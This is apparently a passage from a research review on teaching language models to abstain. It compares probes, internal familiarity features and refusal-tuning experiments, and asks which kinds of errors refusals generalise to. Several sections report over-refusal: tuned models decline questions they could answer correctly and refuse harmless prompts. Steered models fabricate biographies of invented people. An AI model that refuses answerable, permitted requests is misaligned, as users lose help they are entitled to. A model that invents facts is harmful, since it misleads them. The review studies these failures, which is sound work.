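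Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels guarantee some of the attention results. Associated errors show a strong flow of information from the subject because the researchers selected them for it. As independent support, they offer two further interventions, one corrupting the hidden states of the subject tokens and the other corrupting those of the last token. Both had large effects on correct answers and associated errors, and smaller effects on unassociated errors. But the subject's hidden states can influence the answer only through attention, so corrupting them disrupts much of the same path that the labelling step blocked. The probe results are less circular, because the labelling rule doesn't require a classifier to do badly on associated errors.

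Blocking attention hides the subject's name as well as any facts the model has learned about the person. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston could still guess that her father's surname was Johnston. If the block removed that clue, the guess could be labelled an associated error. The pattern across popularity levels suggests that such guesses are not the main source of associated errors, because a model can guess from a surname just as easily for obscure people, and only 1% of the least popular subjects produced associated errors.

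The prompt templates are a more serious concern for the unassociated group. Cheang and colleagues expected this group's hidden states to cluster because the "shared features of the prompt template" dominate them. The cluster may represent a question about a father, with little information about the person, rather than a general state of ignorance. A probe could also score higher by recognising the relation if, for example, the model knows spouses more often than dates of birth. Training a probe on three relations and testing it on the fourth would show how much of the 0.93 remains on a new kind of question.

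The low score for associated errors may be partly due to limited data. LLaMA-3-8B's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and the probe was trained on 2,000 examples, so it may have missed a real but faint pattern. Cheang and colleagues had only 1,406 associated errors in total, so they could not have trained on many more. The score of 0.69 is therefore a lower bound on how well these errors could be detected from the hidden states. Still, the gap between the two kinds of error is large with the same probe and the same amount of data.

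The choice of relations also limits the result. To test memory, the researchers excluded relations that a model can often guess from surface patterns, such as citizenship. The test therefore largely leaves out errors that a model makes by guessing a country from a surname, which Wang, Dong and colleagues studied in artificial data.

### Features for familiar names

Other researchers have found parts of the hidden state that track whether a model knows a person, film or place. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state *x* as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

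*x* ≈ Σ *a*ⱼ*d*ⱼ + *b*

Each *d*ⱼ is a direction, *a*ⱼ is how active it is, and *b* is a constant. Training pushes most of the *a*ⱼ to zero, so only a few directions describe any one state. Researchers can then look for directions that are active only on a particular kind of input.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They scored each direction by the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown entities that did. They then kept the directions with the highest minimum score across the four entity types, which ruled out directions that worked only for, say, basketball players.

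The best directions came from the middle layers. One was active on the real film title "12 Angry Men" and another on the invented "20 Angry Men". The directions also behaved as expected on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. The same method worked on Llama 3.1 8B, so the finding isn't specific to Gemma.

The researchers then added these directions to the hidden states of the 2-billion-parameter chat model. Strengthening the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one case made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. When the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply.

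This is the best internal evidence that abstention can generalise. Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, before Google fine-tuned it for chat. Google's technical report on Gemma 2 mentions fine-tuning data that encourages refusals in order to reduce hallucinations. Refusal training therefore appears to have taught the model to say "I don't know" in response to a signal that pre-training had already produced. The signal covers films and songs as well as players, so a model that learned to use it could also decline questions about names missing from the refusal data. However, the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama, and the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states they altered.

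The features probably won't detect most associated errors. Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities with mixed results, which left out many cases in which a model has learned about a person but gets one fact wrong. The name "Barack Obama" would activate the known-entity feature whether the model gave his birthplace as Honolulu or Chicago. In this respect the result agrees with Cheang and colleagues, who found that hidden states mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject.

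A second search came closer to detecting wrong answers. Ferrando and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, removed its refusals, and looked for a direction that separated correct answers from errors just before the model began to answer. The best single direction had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about missing information, such as a description of a fire whose cause remained under investigation. This suggests a general representation of "not known", but with an AUROC this low, a model that relied on the direction alone would refuse many questions it could answer.

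### Probes for truthfulness and where they transfer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found stronger signals of whether an answer was correct by reading the model's hidden state at the answer itself. Earlier probes usually read the last token of the reply or of the prompt, but a reply often continues past the answer. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", Orgad and colleagues read the hidden state at "Hartford". They tested four Mistral and Llama models on ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics and sentiment analysis.

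| AUROC on TriviaQA | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Lowest token score within the answer, no probe | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The figure for the end of the question matters most for refusal tuning, because a model that has to say "I don't know" in place of an answer must decide before writing one. It can therefore use only the weaker signal of 0.76 or 0.77. In the padding version of R-Tuning, the model states whether it is sure after it has answered, when the stronger signal is available. But the training examples contain only correct answers, so the model has no direct way to learn this signal.

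Orgad and colleagues' results are consistent with those of Cheang and colleagues, because a detector can miss a whole class of errors and still have a high AUROC. On a mixture of errors, a detector's AUROC is the average of its scores on each kind, weighted by how common they are. In LLaMA's mixture, 84% of errors were unassociated. A detector that scored 0.93 on those and 0.50, no better than guessing, on associated errors would still score 0.86 overall, slightly above the scores of both probes at the answer token. Researchers would have to report scores for the two kinds separately to show whether those probes detect associated errors.

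Orgad and colleagues also found that the probes transferred poorly between datasets. The probes carried over between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, but on tasks that need different skills, such as sentiment analysis, they were no better than simple measures of the model's output confidence, and sometimes worse. The researchers concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth. If so, refusal tuning on trivia could teach a model to decline other factual questions but not mathematics problems it would get wrong.

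*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports contrary evidence. Probes trained on many different datasets generalised well enough to new domains and tasks for the paper to argue that models have a shared representation of truthfulness. Both findings could be correct, because a probe trained on a narrow set of questions can rely on features peculiar to them, while one trained on varied data is more likely to use features that work across tasks. If fine-tuning behaves the same way, training on refusal data from many subjects and formats should generalise further than training on the same amount from one dataset.

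Orgad and colleagues also studied errors that a model makes despite having the right answer available. In some cases the hidden states distinguished the correct answer from the wrong one, yet the model consistently produced the wrong one. Its repeated answers would suggest confidence, but the model might still learn to abstain in these cases by using the information in its hidden states. Abstaining would be a poor remedy, though, since training could have taught the model to give the correct answer instead.

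### Familiarity comes in degrees

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked whether familiarity is a yes-or-no signal or a matter of degree. He used 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, sorted into ten levels of popularity, and 240 invented names. Probes read the hidden state at the end of a question such as "Who is [name]?" in twelve models from four families. In the largest model of each family, the probes separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier given only the names' spelling reached 0.79, so spelling could account for much of the signal, but probably not all of it.

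In models trained heavily on Polish text, the probe's score also correlated with popularity, measured by page views. The rank correlation was 0.57 in Bielik-11B, compared with 0.09 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.11 in Qwen3-14B. Continued training on Polish raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. Because the architecture stayed the same in these two comparisons, exposure to the subject matter explains the difference better than model size does.

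Familiarity is still an imperfect guide to correctness. Bielik-11B's share of correct answers rose from 6% for the least popular entities to 68% for the most popular, so about a third of its answers were wrong even where familiarity was highest. A refusal-tuned model that relied on familiarity would tend to give those wrong answers instead of refusing. If it required more familiarity before answering, to avoid these errors, it would also refuse many questions it could answer correctly.

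Brzezinka then added a familiarity direction to Gemma-4-12B while it answered questions about athletes. Steering the model towards "unfamiliar" on questions about well-known athletes raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards "familiar" on questions about obscure and invented athletes lowered refusals from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who didn't exist. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and often produced gibberish. The experiment covered one model and 42 athletes in each group. It used the same athletes to find and test the direction, so the effect may be smaller on new names.

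### Abstention and safety refusals share machinery

If "I don't know" and "I can't help with that" depend on the same internal features, training one could change the other. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four similar prompts. In one set, the prompts ask for the phone number of a fictional character, a neighbour, the Library of Congress and the management office of an apartment building. A model should refuse the first request because it has no answer and the second because answering would invade the neighbour's privacy. The last two are harmless controls.

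For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues averaged the difference in hidden state between the refused prompts and their controls. Across six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the two average directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. The researchers also report that 92% to 95% of each direction's length lies along a shared direction halfway between them. These percentages follow from the cosine similarity, so they add no evidence, and even two unrelated directions (cosine 0) would give 71%.

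The two kinds of refusal overlap unevenly. A probe trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, while one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Features specific to each kind of refusal became strong only in the last layers, where one direction was associated with words about uncertainty and the other with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues infer that a model selects refusal first and the reason for it later.

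Part of the shared direction may represent an upcoming refusal, since all six models refused every refusal prompt in the set. The similarity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model detects ignorance and harm in the same way. The knowledge prompts also asked about fictional or unverifiable things, so they provide little evidence about ordinary questions that one model can answer and another can't.

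*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Hawasly, Boughorbel and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and found less similarity between them than Son and colleagues did. In Gemma-2-9B, the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities had a similarity of 0.69 with the direction for safety refusals from the same dataset, but only 0.30 with the one from another dataset. Son and colleagues matched the wording of their prompts, which may partly explain their higher figures. Yet adding any of the eleven directions had almost the same effect. At high strength, Gemma refused between 88% and 100% of harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal.

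Training produced a similar spillover. Son and colleagues trained for abstention with Zhu and colleagues' CRaFT method and for safety with a separate dataset, trying both orders. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with THS calculated from the model's shares of right and wrong answers. The last column covers harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA refused | THS | MMLU accuracy | Harmless prompts refused |
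|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 0 | 62.9% | 26.4% |
| Abstention only | 51.6% | 8.7% | 39.7% | 23.7 | 65.5% | 59.6% |
| Safety only | 48.5% | 19.2% | 32.3% | −12.8 | 57.4% | 12.4% |
| Abstention, then safety | 57.5% | 12.0% | 30.5% | 19.1 | 61.8% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then abstention | 42.2% | 8.3% | 49.5% | 15.6 | 46.6% | 74.8% |

Safety training alone nearly doubled Llama's refusals on trivia, and correct answers made up almost all of the net loss in answers. The model refused more often but was no better at choosing what to refuse. The effect varied by model, with a THS of about 2 for Gemma and 9 for Qwen after the same training. Conversely, abstention training more than doubled Llama's refusals of harmless prompts.

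Teaching abstention before safety preserved more correct answers in all three models. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training makes a model generally reluctant to respond, and that later abstention training makes this worse. A simpler explanation, that the last stage has the most influence, fits the figures for harmless prompts. The safety dataset also teaches models to answer harmless prompts, so placing it last would undo some over-refusal. But this explanation doesn't account for the fall in MMLU accuracy under the reverse order, which left Llama with a lower score than either stage alone.

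The benefit of training abstention first was also less consistent on Natural Questions. By the same calculation, Gemma scored a THS of about 14 with abstention first and 3 with safety first, but Llama and Qwen scored slightly higher with safety first, by about 1 point and 0.2 points. The order of training therefore affects how often a model refuses more reliably than how well it chooses which questions to refuse.

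### A readable signal may go unused

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information, but not that this information affects whether the model answers. In Brzezinka's tests, Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM all carried a familiarity signal, yet none of them refused once in 1,600 answers. Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians, but 3% of the time for cities. Its training seems to have linked refusal partly to whether a question is biographical. About 90% of the answers it did give were still wrong.

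Refusal tuning could also teach a model to refuse based on a question's topic, even when its hidden states contain a good signal of ignorance. CASAL, a method that trains on such internal signals, is meant to avoid leaving it to fine-tuning which of the two triggers refusal.

Fine-tuning can change the hidden states or combine information from several layers, so a weak probe result, such as the AUROC of 0.69 for associated errors, doesn't rule out better refusals after training. However, Cheang and colleagues found little sign of them in their own tuning test.

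Steering experiments come closer to showing what a model uses, but a large artificial change to its activations can cause a refusal through a mechanism that ordinary questions never activate. Removing a signal is more informative. When Ferrando and colleagues did this in a model that Google had already trained to refuse, it refused less often. A direct test for refusal tuning would remove the familiarity signal before training. If the tuned model still learned the refusals in its training set but no longer refused questions about new unfamiliar names, that would show that the generalisation depended on the signal.

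## Controlled training experiments: refusal taught on one kind of error and tested on another

A probe shows which errors a tuned model could recognise, but to find out which errors it avoids by refusing to answer, researchers have to control the refusals in its training data and test it on a different kind of error. The case that refusal transfers is strongest where the model has learned too little to answer.

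### A default response to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the targets of its unfamiliar training examples. When a training question is familiar, the pre-trained model already links it to the right answer, so the example is easy to fit. When the question is unfamiliar, the model has no such link to strengthen. It can still lower its loss by learning what kind of response such questions usually get. The researchers call the best response of this sort an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

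P_unf = argmin Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum is over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target for the i-th example, L is the loss, and P is a single distribution over responses that does not depend on the question.

The blind guess that minimises cross-entropy loss matches the distribution of the training targets. That guess is always to refuse if every unfamiliar example has "I don't know" as its target, and it is a plausible name if the targets are people's names. The refusal rate in a region of overlapping hidden states can be calculated the same way, so the hypothesis in effect treats all unfamiliar questions as one such region.

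Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, first with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They trained one model on unfamiliar questions whose target answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and another on unfamiliar questions whose target answers were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

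The researchers then applied the idea to refusals, using TriviaQA. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the pre-trained model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They fine-tuned one model to give the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. They fine-tuned another to say "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions. It still answered familiar test questions mostly correctly, and it refused more often as questions became less familiar.

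The researchers trained a control model on the same number of "I don't know" targets but spread them over the questions without regard to familiarity. Its responses did not vary with familiarity. A model therefore learns to decline what it doesn't know only if the refusals in its training data are assigned to the questions it doesn't know.

The same default appeared when Kang and colleagues replaced the target answers with rewards: 2 points for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one, and either −3 or 0 for abstaining, depending on the model. A guess that is right with probability *q* earns 5*q* − 3 points on average. This beats −3 whenever *q* is above 0, but it beats 0 only if *q* is above 60%. On unfamiliar questions, the models that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed, while those that lost nothing abstained.

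These experiments show transfer to new questions, but not to new kinds of question, because the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. They also don't show what a model does with partly familiar questions, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge are common. Their measure of familiarity counts wrong answers, so a question about a famous person would count as completely unfamiliar if the model got it wrong 12 times out of 12. Their explanation gives no reason to expect the model to refuse such a question, because a model falls back on the blind guess when it has no useful association, whereas these errors come from a strong but misleading one.

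### Training on ignorance, testing on misleading associations

Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 unassociated errors, which depend little on what the model learned about the person in the question, and another on 1,000 associated errors, which depend on it strongly. In both training sets, they replaced each wrong answer with one of ten refusal phrases and added 1,000 questions the model had answered correctly, with its answers unchanged. They trained for one pass through the data with QLoRA, a method that freezes a compressed copy of the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The test had 200 questions of each kind, and any response that matched one of the ten phrases counted as a refusal.

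The model trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new unassociated errors, which agrees with the results of Kang and colleagues. It refused only 28% of associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, so the 28% is not evidence of partial transfer. With 200 questions in each group, the experiment could have missed a true refusal rate up to about 7 percentage points higher for associated errors than for correctly answered questions, but that would still be a small benefit.

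The tuned model made poor use of information in its hidden states that could distinguish unassociated errors from correct answers. Before tuning, a probe that Cheang and colleagues trained on the same numbers of unassociated errors and correct answers flagged 87% of those errors and wrongly flagged only 7.5% of correct answers. At the lowest threshold they report, it flagged 90% and wrongly flagged 17%. The tuned model caught fewer errors than the probe and rejected more correct answers, so overlap between hidden states doesn't explain why it refused so many correct answers. One pass through 2,000 examples may have been too little training for the model to separate the two groups accurately. Training may also have favoured refusals because their wording was more uniform than that of the answers.

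Training on associated errors worked badly even on new errors of the same kind, of which the model refused only 33%. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of these errors, but they measured refusals only on new questions. Testing the tuned model on its 1,000 training errors would show whether it had failed to learn those refusals, in which case longer training might have helped, or had learned them but failed to extend them to new people.

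This model also refused only 23.5% of unassociated errors, although these are much easier to tell apart from correct answers. According to the blind-guess hypothesis, it kept guessing about people it knew little about because hardly any of the training questions taught it to respond differently. For all 2,000 of those questions, the model either recalled the answer or had a strong association.

Cheang and colleagues did not tune a model on both kinds of error together, although a developer who sorts questions by correctness will collect both. Their probe results suggest that mixing the two could make tuning less effective. A probe trained on both kinds scored an AUROC of about 0.8 on unassociated errors, compared with about 0.9 for one trained on unassociated errors alone. Part of that drop may be because the mixed training set had the same total number of errors, and therefore fewer unassociated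 ones.

### What the remaining errors look like

Unassociated errors are by far the most common outcome in the full dataset, so a test with equal numbers of each kind of question doesn't show how the tuned model would perform there. Applying the measured refusal rates to the full counts gives an estimate, assuming that the 200 test questions represent their groups and that tuning makes the model withhold some answers without changing the rest.

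| LLaMA-3-8B, trained on unassociated errors | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers given | 3,506 | 2,472 |
| Associated errors given | 1,406 | 1,012 |
| Unassociated errors given | 7,381 | 1,329 |
| Questions answered | 12,293 | 4,813 |
| Share of answers that are correct | 28.5% | 51% |
| Associated errors as a share of all errors | 16% | 43% |

This is a success by most standards, since the model avoids about 6,400 errors, loses about 1,000 correct answers, and nearly doubles the share of its answers that are correct. Its Truthful Helpfulness Score is about 12.5, compared with 28.5 for refusing every wrong answer and no correct ones. Almost all of the benefit comes from unassociated errors. If the dataset had contained only the correct answers and the associated errors, the share of correct answers would have fallen from 71.4% to 70.9%, and the score would have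 been slightly negative.

The mix of errors matters most for well-known people. If the refusal rates for the whole dataset also held in the top third of the popularity scale, the share of correct answers there would rise from 52% to about 69%, and associated errors would rise from 29% to about 62% of all errors. These figures are rougher than those for the whole dataset because refusal rates probably vary with popularity.

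Tuning would also make the remaining errors harder to detect from the answer's probability. That probability is good at detecting unassociated errors but useless for associated ones, so its overall AUROC would fall from about 0.80 before tuning to 0.70 afterwards. The true figure is probably lower still, because the unassociated errors that survive tuning are likely to be those that look most like knowledge. If users see fewer wrong answers and trust the rest more, they would be relying on answers whose correctness is harder to judge from the model's confidence.

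### Invented people with informative surnames

Wang and colleagues chose in advance which facts their models would be trained on, so they did not have to sort errors afterwards. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on texts about 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded texts for each. The training data contained nothing about the other 10,000, so any answer about them had to be a guess.

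The researchers used surnames to control how accurate a guess could be. A person's attribute was the one assigned to their surname with probability ρ, and a random value otherwise. At ρ = 0 the surname gave no information about the attribute, and at ρ = 0.9 it predicted the attribute at least 90% of the time. As ρ increased, the models' answers about people absent from the training data matched the attribute assigned to the surname more often.

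Wang and colleagues trained models to refuse by mixing ordinary questions and answers about known people with questions about unknown people, for which the target answer was "I don't know". They matched the names in the two groups so that a model could not tell them apart by, for example, an unusual surname. They then tested the models on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people who had not appeared in this stage of training.

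As ρ increased, the models gave fewer correct answers about known people and refused fewer questions about unknown people. This pattern held at every size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. It shows that stronger correlations made the models worse at distinguishing people they had read about from people they had not. If the models had only become more willing to answer, they would have given more correct answers about known people, but they gave fewer, almost entirely because they refused more of those questions.

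One likely reason is that if the surname gives the right birth city nine times out of ten, a model can fit most of its pre-training text without storing a separate fact about each person. Known and unknown people with the same surname would then produce similar hidden states, and the refusal labels for one group would conflict with the answers for the other. The refusal examples and the test questions had the same correlation at each value of ρ, so refusal training did badly even on the kind of error it was trained on, as it did with the associated errors studied by Cheang and colleagues.

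The drop in refusals is less harmful than it looks, because at ρ = 0.9 most guesses from the surname would be right if the unknown people's attributes follow the same rule. The model also gives fewer correct answers about known people, which is clearly harmful.

Wang and colleagues also created a shortcut in the wording of the questions instead of the surnames. They linked one attribute to a fixed question template with increasing strength, but only in the questions about unknown people. As the link grew stronger, accuracy on known people and refusals for unknown people both fell. Both would fall if the models had partly learned to refuse the template's wording, because they would then decline questions about known people that used it and answer questions about unknown people that did not. Refusal datasets written from a few templates could accidentally create the same problem.

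### No transfer from one attribute to another

Wang and colleagues trained separate copies of a medium-sized model on refusals about one, two, and so on up to six attributes, then tested each copy on all six. Even without any misleading correlation (ρ = 0), learning to refuse questions about some attributes did not make the models refuse questions about the others. For example, a model might decline to say where an unknown person was born and still name that person's employer.

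The models could have learned a broader rule from the same training data. If the refusals covered only birth cities, no training example asked about an unknown person's employer. The rule "refuse if the name is unfamiliar" would therefore have fitted the data as well as "refuse if the name is unfamiliar and the question is about a birth city", but the models learned the narrower rule. Over-refusal was also confined to the attributes used in training, and accuracy on the rest did not fall.

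Wang and colleagues kept refusals at 12% of the training data, so covering more attributes left fewer refusal examples for each, and refusal of each one became somewhat weaker. Using different unknown people for each attribute gave the models more names to learn from, but did not produce transfer either.

This result counts against the strict form of the blind-guess hypothesis, in which a model has a single default response for everything unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues could not have seen such a result, because they trained and tested on the same mixture of questions. It also conflicts with the finding that one internal feature in Gemma 2 marks unknown films, songs, cities and players alike. The models differ most obviously in their training. Gemma 2 learned from a vast range of text, in which a single signal for unfamiliar names would be useful in many places. The synthetic models learned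 only six kinds of fact from a set of templates, so a signal shared by all six would have been of little use. TriviaQA also covers many kinds of question, so a rule limited to one kind would not fit its refusals. The lack of transfer may therefore result from narrow training, and it would be risky to assume that large models behave the same way.

### Targeted refusals in ordinary fine-tuning data

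A study of larger, ordinarily pre-trained models also found that refusals can have narrow effects, though it dealt with unanswerable questions instead of failures of recall. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the fine-tuning examples that most affect whether a model abstains. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. The influence of example *z* on a behaviour *f* is

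I(*z*) = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇L(*z*)

Here ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the weights, ∇*f* is the same gradient for the behaviour, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. For *f* they used the probability of abstaining on 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise.

The researchers took 64,000 examples from a public instruction dataset and ranked them by influence. They replaced the responses of 1,600 examples (2.5%) at one end of the ranking with abstention phrases, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained on data in which they had rewritten 1,600 random examples instead. They did this for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Rewriting the selected examples' responses reliably increased abstention, while giving those examples extra weight or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects.

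| OLMo2-7B | Unanswerable questions declined | Share of abstentions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 46.9% | 77.0% |
| 1,600 random examples rewritten | 50.2% | 72.7% |
| 1,600 influential examples rewritten | 63.3% | 67.7% |

The gains were largest on the two types of question used to select the examples, and much smaller on opinion questions. On questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting influential examples often produced smaller gains than rewriting random ones. Rewriting random examples gave a weaker but more even increase across question types, much as Kang and colleagues' control model refused regardless of familiarity.

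Luo and colleagues take this concentration as a sign that the model had not simply become more inclined to refuse, but its decisions about when to abstain were no more accurate overall. OLMo2-7B was right about whether to abstain 70.1% of the time before rewriting and 70.0% afterwards. If these figures came from a single pooled set of questions, they would imply that the model wrongly declined about 11% of answerable questions before and about 25% afterwards. Most of the additional correct abstentions would then have been offset by additional mistaken ones.

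The narrowness comes partly from the method, since the researchers chose the examples for their effect on two kinds of question. It doesn't show that a refusal set built to cover many kinds would fail to generalise. But models of up to 7 billion parameters also learned to abstain unevenly across kinds of question, which makes the synthetic result harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of tiny models.

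### Separating the cause of an error from the type of question

The two refusal-tuning experiments changed different things between training and testing. Cheang and colleagues tested new people on the same four templates. The 82% refusal rate shows transfer to new people, but a model could achieve it with a rule that applies only to those four questions. When Wang and colleagues tested transfer between attributes at ρ = 0, they changed the type of question, but the cause of error was still that the model had never read about the person. Neither experiment shows what happens when both the cause of error and the type of question change.

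In the real data, the two kinds of error may also be spread unevenly across the four templates. The refusal rates for each template would show how much of the gap between 82% and 28% comes from this unevenness.

A follow-up could vary both factors at once in the synthetic setting. The researchers would link only half of the surnames to attributes. They would then teach refusals only for unknown people with unlinked surnames, and only on three of the six attributes. Four groups of test questions would separate the effects:

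| Unknown people in the test | Attributes with refusal training | Attributes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinked surnames | New people only | New type of question |
| Linked surnames | New cause of error | New cause and new type |

A fall in refusals from left to right would show the effect of a new type of question, and a fall from top to bottom would show the effect of a new cause. Each group would also need known people with the same kinds of surname, paired with the same questions, because a refusal rate is hard to interpret without the rate at which the model refuses questions it can answer.

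The experiment would be most informative on a model with ordinary pre-training, which may already have a general signal for unfamiliar names. Wang and colleagues have most of the materials for it, since their tests of error detection taught the invented people to SmolLM2-1.7B, which had been pre-trained on ordinary text. If refusals carried over to new attributes in that model, the failure in the small models would look like a result of narrow pre-training. If they carried over to new attributes but not to linked surnames, the cause of the error would be what limits how far refusals generalise.

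## Tests on other datasets and tasks: the case that abstention is a general skill

Models with ordinary pre-training may generalise better than the small synthetic ones that Wang, Dong and colleagues trained, because some already have internal features that mark unfamiliar names of many kinds. Refusal tuning may only need to connect such features to the words "I don't know". If the training questions cover many subjects, that connection is also simpler than a separate rule for each subject.

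If abstention is a general skill, a tuned model should decline questions it would get wrong, even on subjects, datasets and tasks that its tuning didn't cover, and still answer those it can get right. It should also need few examples, because it doesn't have to learn from scratch to detect which questions it would get wrong.

### R-Tuning and the "meta-skill"

Zhang and colleagues argued for this view in 2023, using LLaMA models that are now several generations old. In their single-task tests, they trained on half of the subjects in ParaRel or MMLU and tested on the other half. They also trained a model on a mixture of five datasets: ParaRel, MMLU, HotpotQA (questions whose answers draw on several documents), and WiCE and FEVER (judging whether evidence supports a claim). They tested this model on 10,000 questions from a sixth dataset, HaluEval.

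Their main measure is average precision. They rank a model's answers from most to least confident. For each correct answer, they calculate the share of answers up to and including that one that are correct, then average those shares. With two right and two wrong answers, the order right, right, wrong, wrong scores 1; right, wrong, right, wrong scores (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83; and wrong, wrong, right, right scores (1/3 + 1/2)/2, or about 0.42.

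Average precision is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. It also rises with accuracy, because ranking the answers at random scores roughly the share that are right. It doesn't count refusals, so a model that outputs "I am sure" after every answer can score 1 if it gives "sure" a higher probability, even slightly, for every right answer than for any wrong one.

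| Average precision (%) on unseen questions | R-Tuning | Ordinary tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, new subjects, 3B | 69.4 | 68.4 |
| ParaRel, new subjects, 7B | 74.6 | 78.1 |
| ParaRel, new subjects, 13B | 77.3 | 64.1 |
| MMLU, new subjects, 3B | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| MMLU, new subjects, 7B | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| MMLU, new subjects, 13B | 77.4 | 67.4 |
| HaluEval, 3B | 73.9 | 72.1 |
| HaluEval, 7B | 77.2 | 76.2 |
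| HaluEval, 13B | 80.4 | 75.7 |

R-Tuning scores higher than ordinary tuning in seven of the nine comparisons, but by more than three points only with the 13-billion-parameter (13B) model. The largest gap is on ParaRel, mainly because ordinary tuning scores 14 points lower with the 13B model than with the 7B model, while R-Tuning scores less than 3 points higher. The paper gives one score per model and no estimate of how much scores vary between training runs.

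The HaluEval result is also weaker evidence than it seems that a model can notice when it can't recall a fact, because every HaluEval question comes with a passage of relevant knowledge. Three of the five training datasets supply evidence too. A model can therefore do well by noticing when it has misread a passage, which is a different ability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on several datasets strengthens the skill, but they compare R-Tuning only with ordinary tuning on the same five datasets. Testing that conclusion would require comparing R-Tuning on five datasets with R-Tuning on one.

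The unsupervised version of R-Tuning also beat an ordinarily tuned model that answered each question ten times and used the agreement among its answers as its confidence. On new ParaRel subjects, the 13B models scored 80.9 and 69.1. Part of this gap reflects accuracy, because the R-Tuning model got 48% of the questions right and the other model 41%. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the other model's answers by the R-Tuning model's "sure" probability alone, the score fell to 50.5, about 10 points above a random order. Either the learned confidence applies mainly to a model's own answers, or much of R-Tuning's ranking comes from the probability of the answer itself, which is part of the main measure and needs no refusal training.

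### What the refusals themselves show

Zhang and colleagues' replacement version, which writes a refusal in place of an answer, gives better evidence for a general skill. They report how often the tuned model answered and how accurate the original model was on those same questions. These figures are enough to calculate how often the tuned model refused questions that the original got wrong, and how often it refused questions that the original got right.

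| Refused by the replacement version | Training subjects: original wrong | Training subjects: original right | New subjects: original wrong | New subjects: original right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, 3B | 80% | 12% | 69% | 37% |
| ParaRel, 7B | 80% | 16% | 84% | 49% |
| ParaRel, 13B | 84% | 17% | 86% | 40% |
| MMLU, 3B | 94% | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| MMLU, 7B | 92% | 85% | 89% | 82% |
| MMLU, 13B | 68% | 43% | 65% | 37% |

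On ParaRel, abstention generalised to new subjects. The 13B model refused 86% of the questions on these subjects that the original model had got wrong and 40% of those the original had got right, so it was not refusing at random. Questions on the new subjects probably require different kinds of fact. If so, the 13B model showed the transfer that Wang, Dong and colleagues failed to find in their small models.

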